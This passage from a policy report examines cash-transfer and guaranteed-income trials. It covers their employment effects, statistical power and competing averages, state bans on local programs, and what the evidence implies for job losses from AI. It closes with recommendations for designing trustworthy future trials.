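| Compton Pledge, California | 695 | 1,402 | $12,000 | −5 points |

The average for these four implies that raising a household's income by 10% reduces employment by about 1.8%. This response is slightly stronger than two major reviews of earlier research suggested, but within the range of individual studies.

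The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) draws on randomized trials, other comparisons and participants' own accounts from more than 40 pilots. Its main finding is that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of the programs with relevant data. It also credits the cash with better-paid jobs, new qualifications, small businesses, and more time for children and art.

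AEI takes no institutional positions. Corinth and Mayhew neither endorse nor oppose a guaranteed income, but they advise policymakers to be cautious about applying the pilots' results to a national program. The Economic Security Project, by contrast, wants governments to end work requirements in public assistance and spend the administrative savings on cash. It also wants officials to disregard guaranteed income payments when deciding who qualifies for other benefits. Fox News' *How guaranteed income advocates strive to turn cash assistance into policy* (2026) reports that the group has urged lawmakers to build guaranteed income into existing welfare, child welfare and job-training budgets as pandemic relief money runs out. Fox News' *California guaranteed income advocacy group recommends permanent policy* (2026) reports that it has also proposed a permanent program in California funded by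 local taxes.

An organization with a policy goal can still be right about the evidence. The sides disagree because they included different studies, combined them differently and counted different results as success.

### What a small trial can detect

Most of the pilots were too small to measure a realistic effect on employment. Suppose that 60% of people would have a job without the payments. The standard error of the difference between two groups of n people each is then

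√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / n)

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For that, the true effect has to be at least about 2.8 times the standard error. With 335 people per group, the standard error is 3.8 points, so the trial can reliably detect only effects of about 11 points or more. To detect an effect of 2 points, it would need about 9,400 people per group.

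Only eight of the 30 trials had more than 335 people in the treatment group, half had 151 or fewer, and none had 9,400. Even the OpenResearch trial, with a standard error of 1.7 points, could reliably detect only effects of about 5 points or more.

Suppose the payments really reduce employment by 2 percentage points. A trial with 335 people per group would have about an 8% chance of finding a significant effect. To be significant, its estimate would have to be more than 7 points, over three times the true effect. The trial would also have about a 30% chance of finding that employment had gone up. Advocates and opponents who cite only the trials that support their side will therefore always have some to choose from.

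These figures count only people who answered the final survey. Attrition averaged 37% in the 26 trials for which Corinth and Mayhew could calculate it, so most trials were even less precise than their enrollment suggests.

### Why the averages disagree

Combining many small trials can make up for their imprecision, but the result depends on how much weight each trial gets. Suppose one trial with 1,000 people per group finds a 4-point decrease, and four trials with 100 people per group find increases that average 5 points. If every trial counts equally, the average is a 3.2-point increase. A precision-weighted average weights each trial by one divided by the square of its standard error, so the large trial here counts ten times as much as each small one, and the average is a 1.4-point decrease.

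The real trials show a similar pattern. Corinth and Mayhew report the simple average, the median and the figure for the four largest trials. The other rows use the effects and group sizes in their appendix, and assume the same employment rate in every trial.

| Method | Effect on share employed |
| --- | --- |
| Simple average of all 30 | +0.8 points |
| Median | −0.5 points |
| Precision-weighted average of all 30 | −0.8 points |
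| Precision-weighted average without BIG:LEAP | +0.6 points |
| Simple average of the four largest | −3.2 points |
| Simple average of the other 26 | +1.4 points |

The precision-weighted average depends heavily on BIG:LEAP, which gets about a third of the weight because it enrolled so many people. But 55% of its sample dropped out, which could have biased its results, and weighting by size doesn't correct for that. Still, excluding BIG:LEAP barely changes the average for the largest trials, from a decrease of 3.2 points to one of 3.0.

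The 26 smaller trials vary so much that their average has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Their results are compatible with anything from a decrease of 2 points to an increase of 5, so they do not clearly contradict the larger trials.

The 30 estimates also vary more than chance can easily explain. Their standard deviation is 8.4 points, while sampling error alone would produce about 5, or 6.5 after allowing for average attrition. Some of the extra variation could reflect real differences in effect, since total payments ranged from $2,700 to $36,000 per person and participants ranged from new mothers to people who had been in prison. Corinth and Mayhew found no sign that larger payments, relative to income, had more negative effects, but the estimates are so noisy that they could easily have missed such a pattern. Differences in measurement are another likely cause. Baltimore's published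 figure, for example, counts unpaid work at home as employment.

These trials differ too much for their average to describe any particular policy. OpenResearch provides the best estimate for a payment of $1,000 a month over three years, which is a moderate reduction in work. For the more typical pilot, which paid about $500 a month for a little over a year, the evidence is too weak to distinguish a small decrease in work from a small increase.

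### Comparing people with their earlier selves

Weights explain only part of the disagreement with the Economic Security Project. Several of the most striking examples in its memo compare participants at the end of a pilot with the same people at the start. Employment rose from 37% to 66% in Seattle and from 49% to 63% in Saint Paul, but the memo reports no control group for either pilot.

OpenResearch's data show how misleading results can be without a control group. About 58% of its participants had a job when they enrolled, many of them in the first months of the pandemic. In surveys during the payment period, 74% of the control group had a job. The treated group was about two points lower, at roughly 72%. Without the control group, the trial would have seemed to show that $1,000 a month raised employment by 14 points, the same as in Saint Paul. Employment rose in both groups because the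 economy recovered and because people often join programs for the poor during temporary hardship.

Some of the group's other examples are stronger. In Arlington, Virginia, participants' median income from work rose by 36%, compared with 9% in the control group. Corinth and Mayhew also found a 12-point increase in employment there. In Ithaca, New York, the Economic Security Project reports that full-time employment among participants rose by 10 points and remained higher than in the control group six months after the pilot ended. Corinth and Mayhew list an effect of zero for Ithaca. The two summaries can both be correct, because moving from part-time to full-time work raises full-time employment without changing total employment. But Ithaca had only 110 treated people and 132 controls, so a difference between the groups would have to be about 12 points to be statistically significant.

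Counting the programs that showed an increase is also a weak test. If cash had no effect, about half would show an increase by chance, and more than half would during a recovery. Employment rose relative to the control group in 13 of Corinth and Mayhew's 30 trials, fell in 15 and did not change in two.

The Economic Security Project also treats less work as a benefit when it occurs. It says that in nearly every study where people worked fewer hours, they gave the time to their families, often by dropping a second or third job. It cites single parents in the OpenResearch trial, who were 18% less likely to hold two jobs and spent more and better time with their children, but it does not mention the fall in employment. Vivalt and colleagues found that the reduction in work came mostly from people leaving their main job, and that time spent on child care did not rise noticeably in the sample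 as a whole. Single parents may have been an exception, but their results can't be taken as representative of everyone in the trial.

Corinth and Mayhew's summary is also limited, because it covers only whether people had a job. It leaves out hours, pay and the quality of work, so it would not show a parent cutting back from 60 hours a week to 40. But it is the much safer summary for a legislator who wants to know whether recipients stop working.

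### State bans on local programs

Several states banned local guaranteed income programs before most of this evidence existed. Five states had bans as of spring 2026, according to Local Solutions Support Center's *2026 Mid-Session Trends in State Preemption* (2026): Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas and South Dakota. The center, which opposes state laws that override local governments, also listed active bills in Illinois, North Carolina and Wisconsin.

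Arkansas passed the first ban on guaranteed income programs in 2023. By the time Iowa's legislature voted for a ban in April 2024, a conservative think tank was helping to drive a backlash against the programs, according to Michigan Public's *After a boom in cash aid to tackle poverty* (2024). Only Kansas's ban came after OpenResearch published its results on work in July 2024, so those results cannot have prompted the others.

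Health leaders in Douglas County, Kansas, prompted a state ban when they proposed a guaranteed income for low-income single mothers, a plan described in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Bill stopping cities, counties from using money to create guaranteed income programs*. Governor Laura Kelly, a Democrat, disliked taking power away from local governments but let the ban become law without her signature in April 2025. The Kansas Legislature's *House Bill No. 2101* (2025) bars cities and counties from setting up a guaranteed income program that uses tax revenue unless the legislature approves it. Programs that use only private money are apparently still legal. In February 2026, a state senator introduced a repeal, the Kansas Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 468* (2026).

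The Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 165* (2025), which would have banned local guaranteed income programs, passed the Assembly by 53 votes to 42 and the Senate by 18 to 15, but the governor vetoed it in December 2025. In the veto message, the Wisconsin Office of the Governor (2025) objected to the legislature's repeated attempts to restrict local governments. Evidence about how the payments affect work could not settle that objection, because it concerns who should decide.

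Texas stopped a large program without a statewide ban. Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Harris County, which includes Houston, in April 2024, and the state's supreme court ordered the county to pause its payments. The county later gave up the program, according to Paxton's office in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Defeats Harris County’s Unlawful Guaranteed Income Program*. The state senate voted 22 to 9 for a ban in April 2025, according to KPRC's *Texas Senate approves bill to block Houston’s ‘Uplift Harris’* (2025), but Texas is not among the five states on the 2026 list.

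The North Carolina bill, as summarized in UNC School of Government's *H859 Local Govts/Guaranteed Income Programs* (2025), would exempt programs that require people to look for work, do work or attend training. This suggests that some opponents object to paying people who are not asked to do anything in return, and the polls of the late 1960s showed a similar objection.

Other legislators have instead proposed some form of statewide guaranteed income. *Guaranteed Income Policies Proposed at the State Level* (February 2026), by the supporters' group Legislators for Guaranteed Income, counts more than 20 such bills in 11 states.

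### The argument over OpenResearch's results

After OpenResearch published its trial results, both sides used them. *Guaranteed Failure*, published by the Foundation for Government Accountability, a think tank that wants more states to ban guaranteed income programs, cites a 3.9-point fall in employment and the lack of lasting gains in health or education. Most of this matches the study. But it also says that treated households had $2,500 to $4,100 less income "per month", when the study gives those figures per year. Control households had a total income of about $4,000 a month, so a loss of $4,100 a month would have left the average treated household with no income besides the transfers.

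Supporters complained about the press coverage. In *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted*, Jesús Gerena (2024), who runs UpTogether, a nonprofit that manages guaranteed income programs, objected that many reporters and commentators had concluded that cash makes people "less productive". He thought this reflected stereotypes of poor people as lazy. He listed the shorter hours, lower employment, lost income and lack of any effect on health without disputing the main numbers, and argued that people deserve to get by on one job and to have time for rest and family.

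Gerena reported the benefits more selectively. He wrote that treated people pursued more meaningful work and enrolled in school or training at a higher rate in the final year. In the 2026 revision, the greater interest in meaningful work disappears after adjustment for the number of outcomes tested, and there is no significant overall effect on education.

The two sides also quoted different sizes for the same effect, with the foundation's figure about twice Gerena's. Gerena's 2% is close to the survey estimate in the revised paper, while the foundation's 3.9 points is close to the estimate that adds payroll records.

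Vivalt and colleagues wrote that their results "provide support for both sides of this debate". The cash reduced work without leading to better jobs, but recipients chose to spend part of it on time away from work, which suggests they valued that time highly. As in the 1978 hearings, much of the disagreement is over whether a moderate reduction in work is harmful or beneficial. Gerena also rejected the researchers' call for more studies and wanted governments to start paying people at once.

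## What cash trials can and cannot say about job losses from AI

A cash trial changes the incomes of a few people without changing the economy around them. Vivalt and colleagues studied 1,000 recipients in and around Dallas and Chicago, far too few to affect the number of jobs, wages, rents or taxes in those cities. The trial could therefore measure labor supply, how much people are willing to work. But AI would eliminate jobs by reducing labor demand, the number of workers employers want to hire at given wages. If some people choose to work less, the effect on total employment depends on whether others are available to take their jobs.

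### When there are too few jobs

Suppose a town has 100 workers and 100 jobs, and everyone works. The government introduces a guaranteed income, and five people quit. Nobody is available to replace them, so employment falls from 100 to 95.

Now suppose AI had eliminated 15 of the jobs before the payments began, so that 85 people work and 15 are looking for work. Five people again decide they no longer want a job. If they were already unemployed, no employer loses a worker. If they had jobs, five of the unemployed take their places. Either way, 85 people still work, and the number looking for work falls from 15 to 10.

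A small trial would miss this. In a hypothetical large city with the same shortage, 85% of workers have jobs. Researchers pay a few hundred people, and 5% of them, employed or not, stop wanting to work. Employment among recipients falls by about 4 percentage points, from 85% to about 81%. But people outside the trial take the vacated jobs, so total employment stays the same. The trial correctly measures what recipients did, but it would be a bad forecast of how much a citywide program would reduce employment.

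The effect on the budget also changes, because under an NIT the government pays more to a worker who quits but less to the unemployed person who takes over the job. Burtless calculated that taxpayers spent $3 to raise couples' incomes by $1, assuming that nobody replaced the lost earnings.

The town is still worse off than it was before AI. Fifteen people have no earnings, and the official unemployment rate looks better partly because it excludes people who have stopped looking for work.

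### Wages, matching and lost skills

The example assumes that employers want exactly 85 workers at any wage. If wages can adjust, some of the withdrawals do reduce employment. In a simple model of supply and demand,

fall in employment = withdrawals × d / (d + s)

When wages rise by 1%, employers cut jobs by d% and people work s% more. If d and s are both 0.5 and five people in a workforce of 100 stop working, wages rise by 5% and employment falls by 2.5 jobs. If d is zero, employment does not change. A cash trial cannot change wages, so it measures a drop of five jobs.

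Wages also affect how long a job shortage lasts. If pay falls in occupations with too many applicants, employers may create work for some of the 15 unemployed people, and withdrawals from work will start to reduce employment again. The example with 85 jobs therefore describes the first years after a sudden shock better than the decades that follow.

Filling a job also takes time. Economists often assume that hires depend on both job seekers and vacancies, for example in proportion to √(seekers × vacancies). Under that formula, if 10% of seekers drop out and vacancies stay the same, hires fall by about 5%, and each remaining seeker's chance of finding work rises by about 5%. Not everyone can do every job, so a city can have unemployed programmers and unfilled nursing positions at the same time.

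People who stay out of work for years may lose skills they need when hiring recovers. Price and Song found that parents who received payments in the Seattle and Denver trials earned less decades later, which is consistent with this. In a job shortage, however, whoever takes a job that a recipient leaves keeps skills that would otherwise have faded, so the economy's loss is smaller than the recipients' loss.

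The best evidence on these effects comes from unemployment benefits. When its steel industry was shrinking, Austria extended benefits from at most a year to about four years for long-serving workers aged 50 and over, but only in certain regions. In *Market Externalities of Large Unemployment Insurance Extension Programs*, Lalive, Landais and Zweimüller (2015) found that workers in those regions who did not qualify got jobs faster than similar workers elsewhere, as one would expect from the example when some of their competitors stop looking.

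During the recession that began in 2007, the United States extended unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to as many as 99. States with higher unemployment got longer extensions, so a simple comparison of states would make the benefits look like the cause of the unemployment. *The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions* (Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis, 2019) avoids this problem by using errors in the early unemployment figures, which gave some states longer extensions than their true unemployment rates justified. It estimates that the extensions raised national unemployment by at most 0.3 percentage points. Other economists, led by Marcus Hagedorn, had found a much larger effect, arguing that generous benefits push up wages and discourage employers from creating jobs.

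The estimate based on data errors is more convincing because those errors were unrelated to the state of the local economy. Unemployment benefits should also discourage work more than a guaranteed income of the same size, since they stop when a person finds a job.

Seattle's NIT experiment began during a severe local slump, so it could have directly tested whether scarce jobs changed how people responded to the payments. But random assignment appears to have failed there, so the results cannot reliably show this.

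### Counting the jobs lost to AI

The country is still closer to the town with 100 jobs. Unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). But a shortage of jobs could exist in particular occupations, or develop quickly.

The most widely quoted count of AI job losses comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it counts the job cuts US employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, or 28% of the total. The count for the first 11 months of 2026 was 142,393, up 160% from the same period of 2025.

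Nobody has verified these stated reasons. One executive may blame AI instead of weak sales, while another may avoid mentioning AI because customers would dislike it. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data firm Lightcast, said the data did not show AI replacing workers in large numbers.

The monthly numbers also vary widely. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May, according to CME Group (2026), but for only 1,265 in October. One company's plans may explain much of the rise in November. That month, Ohio-based Procter & Gamble announced that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030, partly because of AI. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 16,807 cuts at consumer products companies and 15,790 in Ohio. If most of these are Procter & Gamble's, many of the jobs counted as cut in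 November will exist for years, and some may never be cut.

Even if the count of job cuts attributed to AI is accurate, it is small compared with normal job turnover. Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) reports that US employers lay off or fire about 21 million workers a year. The cuts attributed to AI in 2026 equal less than 1% of that. Total announced cuts fell by 41% from the year before, but more than half of that drop came from a decline in government cuts, which had been exceptionally high in 2025.

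### Jobs that employers never filled

A more serious problem with the Challenger count is that it includes only layoffs. AI can also reduce employment by leading companies to hire fewer people, and most of the evidence suggests that this is happening. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks AI could perform, especially among young workers. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing jobs any faster than people in other occupations.

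The Dallas Fed found in January 2026 that fewer young people were moving into AI-exposed jobs directly from outside the workforce, for instance from college. Kaymak later found that unemployed people were having more trouble getting work, which the Dallas Fed had not found. In both studies, layoffs were not the cause.

The strongest evidence of harm comes from the payroll company ADP's monthly records through September 2025. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analyzed them in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected whole companies. Employment of experienced workers was stable. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces people's work rather than assists it.

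Interest rates are another possible explanation. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that occupations exposed to AI are common in industries sensitive to interest rates, such as information and finance. Job postings in those occupations peaked in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and then fell about equally for junior and senior roles.

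That last finding and the payroll data could both be right, though they seem to conflict. A company that stops hiring at every level will soon have fewer workers in their early twenties, because those it has grow older and nobody replaces them. Its older workforce will shrink much more slowly. A fall in young workers' employment is therefore a sign of weak hiring, whether or not AI caused it. The ADP study adjusts for companywide changes, which removes the effect of a general hiring freeze but not of one limited to certain occupations.

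Household surveys show less of an effect. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that unemployment among new graduates from June to August 2026, when they enter the job market, had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change the result. Yale's Budget Lab tracks whether workers are moving out of the occupations most at risk, a method described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The Lab's October 2026 analysis still found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

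AI probably explains part of the recent weakness in hiring, but not most of it. *Aggregate or Structural* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), written for the Richmond Fed, found that the chance of finding work had fallen most for unemployed people with stable work histories in occupations exposed to AI. But this group was too small to drive the national decline, and workers in less exposed occupations accounted for about half of it.

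Executives also report small effects in surveys. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that surveyed companies expected little net change in employment in the near term, with larger reductions at bigger firms. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged the labor market effects so far to be small and mixed, and thought most of the transition was still to come. This work dates mostly from June, and the technology has advanced quickly since, so even a correct reading of these data is little help in predicting employment two or three years from now.

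### Workers who lose good jobs

People who lose their jobs to AI may have little in common with the trthe trials' participants. OpenResearch's $1,000 a month equaled about 40% of its participants' household income. For someone who loses a job paying $90,000, the same payment replaces 13% of the lost salary. That is unlikely to make them stop looking for work, but it won't cover a mortgage.

People who lose a steady job also keep losing income long after they find work again, because their next job usually pays less. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records to follow men who had at least three years with their employer when they lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Over 20 years, these men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was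 above 8%. A man who had earned $60,000 a year would lose about $84,000 at the lower unemployment rate and $168,000 at the higher one. A year of $1,000 monthly payments would make up 14% of the smaller loss.

These numbers come from layoffs of all kinds, and layoffs caused by AI could be worse. A factory worker who loses a job in a recession can often return to the same occupation when the recession ends, but that may not be possible if AI has taken over the occupation.

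Finland ran a trial with people who were already unemployed, a situation closer to that of displaced workers. In 2017 and 2018 it gave 2,000 randomly chosen benefit recipients €560 a month, which they kept if they found work. According to Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), the effect on employment was modest. But the payment mostly replaced benefits that recipients would have received anyway, so the trial tested the effect of letting people keep their benefits when they take a job more than the effect of extra income.

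A trial in Germany paid people €1,200 a month for three years and found essentially no effect on whether they worked. A small shift to part-time work cost the government about €90 a month per recipient in lost taxes and social insurance contributions. Recipients' mental health and life satisfaction improved, and a substantial part of the gain lasted after the payments ended, unlike in OpenResearch's trial in Texas and Illinois. But only a little over 100 people received the money, so the German trial could have missed a fall in employment as large as the one OpenResearch found.

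### Payments to whole communities

Alaska has the longest-running universal cash payment. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil wealth fund, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed the same employment trends before the dividend began. The share of Alaskans with jobs did not change, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%.

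Since Alaskans expect the dividend to continue, the study avoids the main weakness of short trials. It also captures the effect of people spending the money. Businesses that sell to local customers, such as shops and restaurants, did better than those that sell out of state, which suggests that residents' spending created jobs that offset some people's decision to work less. But only one state pays a dividend like this, so a local event could have distorted the comparison. And a payment of $1,500 a year is too small to show how people would respond to $12,000.

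Two experiments in rural Kenya measured effects on neighbors and prices by randomizing villages. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied one-time payments of about $1,000 each to 10,500 poor households across 653 villages randomly assigned to treatment or control. The payments equaled more than 15% of the local economy's yearly output. Households that received nothing also spent more, because local businesses earned more. Prices rose by only about 0.1%, and each dollar of payments raised local economic activity by about $2.50.

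The other Kenyan experiment tested a basic income, paying every adult in some villages about 75 cents a day. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compared 295 villages, of which some were promised 12 years of payments, some were promised two years, some received a lump sum, and some were controls. After two years, people in the paid villages were not working less overall, but many had moved from wage work to running their own businesses.

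The Kenyan results show that a trial limited to scattered individuals can miss much of what a large program does. But these effects will not be the same size in an American city. Many Kenyan shops and workers had time to spare, so they could serve more customers without raising prices, and extra cash let poor families start businesses they could not have gotten loans for. In a city with a housing shortage, landlords might take part of a large payment by raising rents.

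Donors abroad financed the Kenyan programs and oil financed Alaska's, so no one in either place paid higher taxes to fund the payments. Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year before taxes recovered any of it. Most of that would have to come from American taxpayers, who would spend less as a result. A tax on wages would also raise less if AI reduced wages, so a program meant to replace lost earnings might need funding from taxes on profits or other income from capital.

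Advocates often argue that cash would keep up demand. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) summarizes the futurist Martin Ford's view that if jobs no longer give people purchasing power, something else must. This argument is good when workers and equipment are idle because too few people are buying, but weaker when companies are selling plenty and need fewer workers to do it. According to Market Realist, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook made a related point about interest rates when she warned that the central bank might be unable to respond to unemployment caused by AI without risking more inflation.

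### Proposals, and a first pilot for displaced workers

Technology executives have made the most ambitious proposals. Mureithi reports that Sam Altman wants people to own a share of the productivity that AI generates, while Elon Musk favors a government-funded "Universal High Income". Neither idea resembles what the trials tested. The payout from a share in AI's output would depend on how well AI companies did as well as on the size of the share. Mureithi, writing for a network of basic income supporters, worries that companies could use a guaranteed payment to win acceptance for disruption while a few owners keep most of the gains.

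Google has helped fund pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area that paid about $1,300 a month for a year, according to Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026). One recipient was a mother with a toddler who was attending community college and took in her mother and sister during the pilot. Her experience is some evidence of how cash helps a struggling family, but little evidence of how a laid-off engineer would use it.

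A pilot called the AI Dividend pays $1,000 a month for a year to people who have lost work or opportunities to AI. It is run by two nonprofits, the AI Commons Project and the tech workers' group What We Will, with involvement from the Fund for Guaranteed Income. Moneywise's *A basic income program trial is sending $1,000 each month* reports 25 to 50 recipients and says they also get help learning new skills. BIEN (2026) reports $300,000 in initial funding and a plan to distribute $3 million in 2026, which the organizers hope AI companies will help fund. The initial funding would pay 25 people for a year, with nothing left for staff or research, and $3 million would pay 250.

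The organizers select eligible applicants on a rolling basis rather than by lottery. They plan to collect data on how the money helps, but no published account of the pilot mentions a control group. Without one, if half the recipients have jobs after a year, nobody will know how many would have found work without the money.

A control group would not help much in a pilot this small. With 50 people in each group, and if 60% would find work without the payments, the pilot could reliably detect only a change in employment of about 27 percentage points or more. It also could not separate the effect of the money from that of the training. The AI Dividend is better understood as aid to a few dozen people and a way to learn how to run such a program, including how to verify that someone lost work to AI.

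Identifying who is out of work because of AI may be impossible in most cases. A company that lays someone off might admit that AI was the reason, but a graduate who sends out 200 applications will never know which jobs AI eliminated. If AI mainly reduces hiring, a program restricted to people AI has harmed would miss most of them.

### Cash and its alternatives

This difficulty is one of the best arguments for a guaranteed income. Unemployment insurance generally requires a recent work history, so it does not help graduates who have never had a job, and it excludes many freelancers. A guaranteed income can cover all of them, whatever the reason they are out of work. It also continues when a person takes a temporary or badly paid job, whereas unemployment benefits usually shrink or stop.

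The Economic Security Project wants governments to start with cash at moments of upheaval, such as a layoff, a birth or release from prison. It argues that the public already believes people deserve help at such times. This fits the old polls, in which many Americans objected mainly to paying people who could work but did not. In an Oakland trial with 300 recipients and 360 controls, recipients had steadier incomes and worried less about bills when pandemic aid ended. However, the organization's most striking results come from new parents, former prisoners and young people leaving foster care, whose needs differ from those of laid-off office workers.

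For people who lose a steady job, one advantage of unemployment insurance is that it pays more to those who lost more. It typically replaces around half of previous wages, up to a cap. In a slump, a government could raise the cap or extend the payments using existing offices and records. Evidence from Austria and the United States suggests that longer benefits do limited damage when jobs are scarce. But benefits end after six months in most states, and Davis and von Wachter found earnings losses that lasted for decades.

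Wage insurance covers part of those later losses by paying workers who take a lower-paid job some of the difference between their old and new wages. Under a federal program for workers who lost jobs to imports, people aged 50 and over could receive half of the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the program appears to have paid for itself. But these workers still had jobs to return to. In a town with 85 jobs for 100 people, wage insurance would help some workers get jobs ahead of others, but would pay nothing to those left without work.

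Retraining has the same limitation unless employers are short of people with particular skills. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) studied the training and income support in the same federal program by comparing workers assigned to government investigators who approved applications at very different rates. Workers approved by a lenient investigator earned about $50,000 more over ten years than those turned down by a strict one. By the end of that period, their yearly earnings were no longer higher. The total gain is substantial, but AI makes it harder to choose what to teach because it may also take over the new occupation.

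A job guarantee is the only one of these policies that adds jobs directly. In the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl, a pilot offered work to everyone who had been unemployed for more than nine months, and nearly all of them accepted. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity reports that long-term unemployment almost disappeared compared with similar towns, with no sign that private employers lost workers. After counting the taxes participants paid and the benefits they stopped drawing, the pilot cost the government about €220 per participant per month. In the example with 85 jobs, ten public jobs would raise employment to 95, while cash alone would raise it only if recipients' spending led businesses to hire. But the pilot covered one small town, and its participants had struggled to find work for a long time. Creating useful work for hundreds of thousands of former programmers or insurance clerks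 would be much harder.

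## How to produce evidence on cash that policymakers can trust

The 1970s experiments and the recent pilots mostly compared cash with whatever aid people could already get. They did not compare it with spending the same amount on longer unemployment benefits or wage insurance, which is the choice a government would face if layoffs rose. A trial could make that comparison, but it will be little use if half of Congress thinks the researchers rigged the result. Most safeguards against that distrust are cheap, and nearly all would have prevented a specific failure in the earlier experiments.

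### Before launch

Sponsors should start by asking people who favor cash and people who oppose it what result would change their minds. Suppose a supporter would drop the idea if it cut employment by more than 8 percentage points, and an opponent would accept it if the cut were below 2. OpenResearch's estimate of a cut of about 4 points would have changed neither person's mind. Sponsors who learn this before spending the money can still add an outcome that matters to both, such as how much family income rises per dollar of tax.

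A trial may not be worth running if no result would change anyone's mind. In *Lessons for Future Public Policy and Research*, Nathan, who had helped develop Nixon's Family Assistance Plan, drew this conclusion from the NIT experiments. He argued that governments should run social experiments only when politicians are genuinely interested in a problem, unsure how to solve it, and willing to consider the approach being tested. He thought the NIT did not meet these conditions because an adequate plan would have cost an extra $20 billion to $25 billion, which the country was not ready to spend even if nobody worked less.

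The researchers should then file a pre-analysis plan, a public statement of their outcomes and methods, before anyone sees results. Much of the dispute over marriage came from choices that such a plan would have settled in 1970: whether to include couples without children, whether to pool families who were also offered job training, and whether the three-year or five-year guarantees were the main test. Cain and Wissoker made different choices from the original team after the first results were public, so a reader could suspect either side of picking the method that gave the answer it preferred. The plan should allow later changes, because researchers learn from the data, but they should label every analysis they add afterward.

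Forecasts are also worth recording before the results are in. Newspapers in 1978 treated the fall in work as a surprise, though economists had expected one. GAO quotes Albert Rees, one of the New Jersey researchers, who wrote in 1977 that the whole team had expected a modest reduction. The results were already in by then, so nobody could check his claim. Collecting forecasts takes little effort. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2022) used a ten-minute online survey in *Predicting adoption of nudges in U.S. cities*.

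A trial with several sites also needs the same rules and questions at each one. GAO found that the four US experiments measured more than 20 outcomes besides work, but only a few, such as spending and changes in who lived together, were measured in all four. The rules also differed. The minimum age at which family members could leave home and still receive benefits was 21 in one experiment and 18 in the others.

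### While the payments run

Staff should enroll everyone first, then run the lottery on a single day and compare the groups before sending any money. In Seattle, where many treated families enrolled months after the controls, this procedure would have exposed any large gap in earnings while staff could still redraw the lottery. OpenResearch followed this procedure and gave everyone equal odds. The rule for redrawing has to be in the pre-analysis plan, or critics can say that the researchers kept drawing until they liked the groups.

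Researchers should also ask participants at enrollment for permission to use their tax, payroll and benefit records. Employers' records suggested a smaller effect on work than surveys did in Gary, but a larger one in OpenResearch's trial, so researchers need both.

Long interviews with a small random sample of participants would help explain the statistical results. Rainwater, in *A Sociologist's View of Income Maintenance Experiments*, complained that after all the expense nobody could say whether people who worked less had meant to, or what was wrong with the marriages that ended. He thought the answers mattered for policy. If most of the extra separations had involved battered wives, for example, few people would count them against the program.

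### Releasing the results

The sponsor should announce the release dates, including one for interim results, before the first payment. OEO rushed out a favorable report in three weeks in 1970, while HEW took 19 months to mention an unfavorable finding. Fixed dates would have kept both agencies from timing their releases to suit the findings. GAO accepted that early results can mislead, but thought that withholding them makes an agency look selective. Delayed results may also never be published. The Gary contractor delivered its final results on work in November 1979, but in GAO's 1981 report, officials said they had not decided whether to publish a final report.

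A second team should reproduce the main results before release, using the raw data, the filed plan and its own code. Nobody did this for the Mincome study of work, and more than 30 years later Riddell and Riddell could not tell how its numbers had been calculated. If the teams disagree and cannot find an error, the report should include both estimates.

A short official table on the first page should give the change in hours worked, the gain in family income, the cost to taxpayers and any change in health, each with its margin of error and time unit. Reporters would then see the size of each effect, which many left out of their coverage in 1978. The table would also make mistakes easier to catch, such as the think tank's claim that OpenResearch's households lost up to $4,100 a month, when the figure was per year.

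### Archives and long-run follow-up

Money for archives and follow-up has to be set aside at the start, because the government that launches a trial may not be in office when it ends, as happened with Mincome. Price and Song could find only about half of the Seattle and Denver families because they had no list of names.

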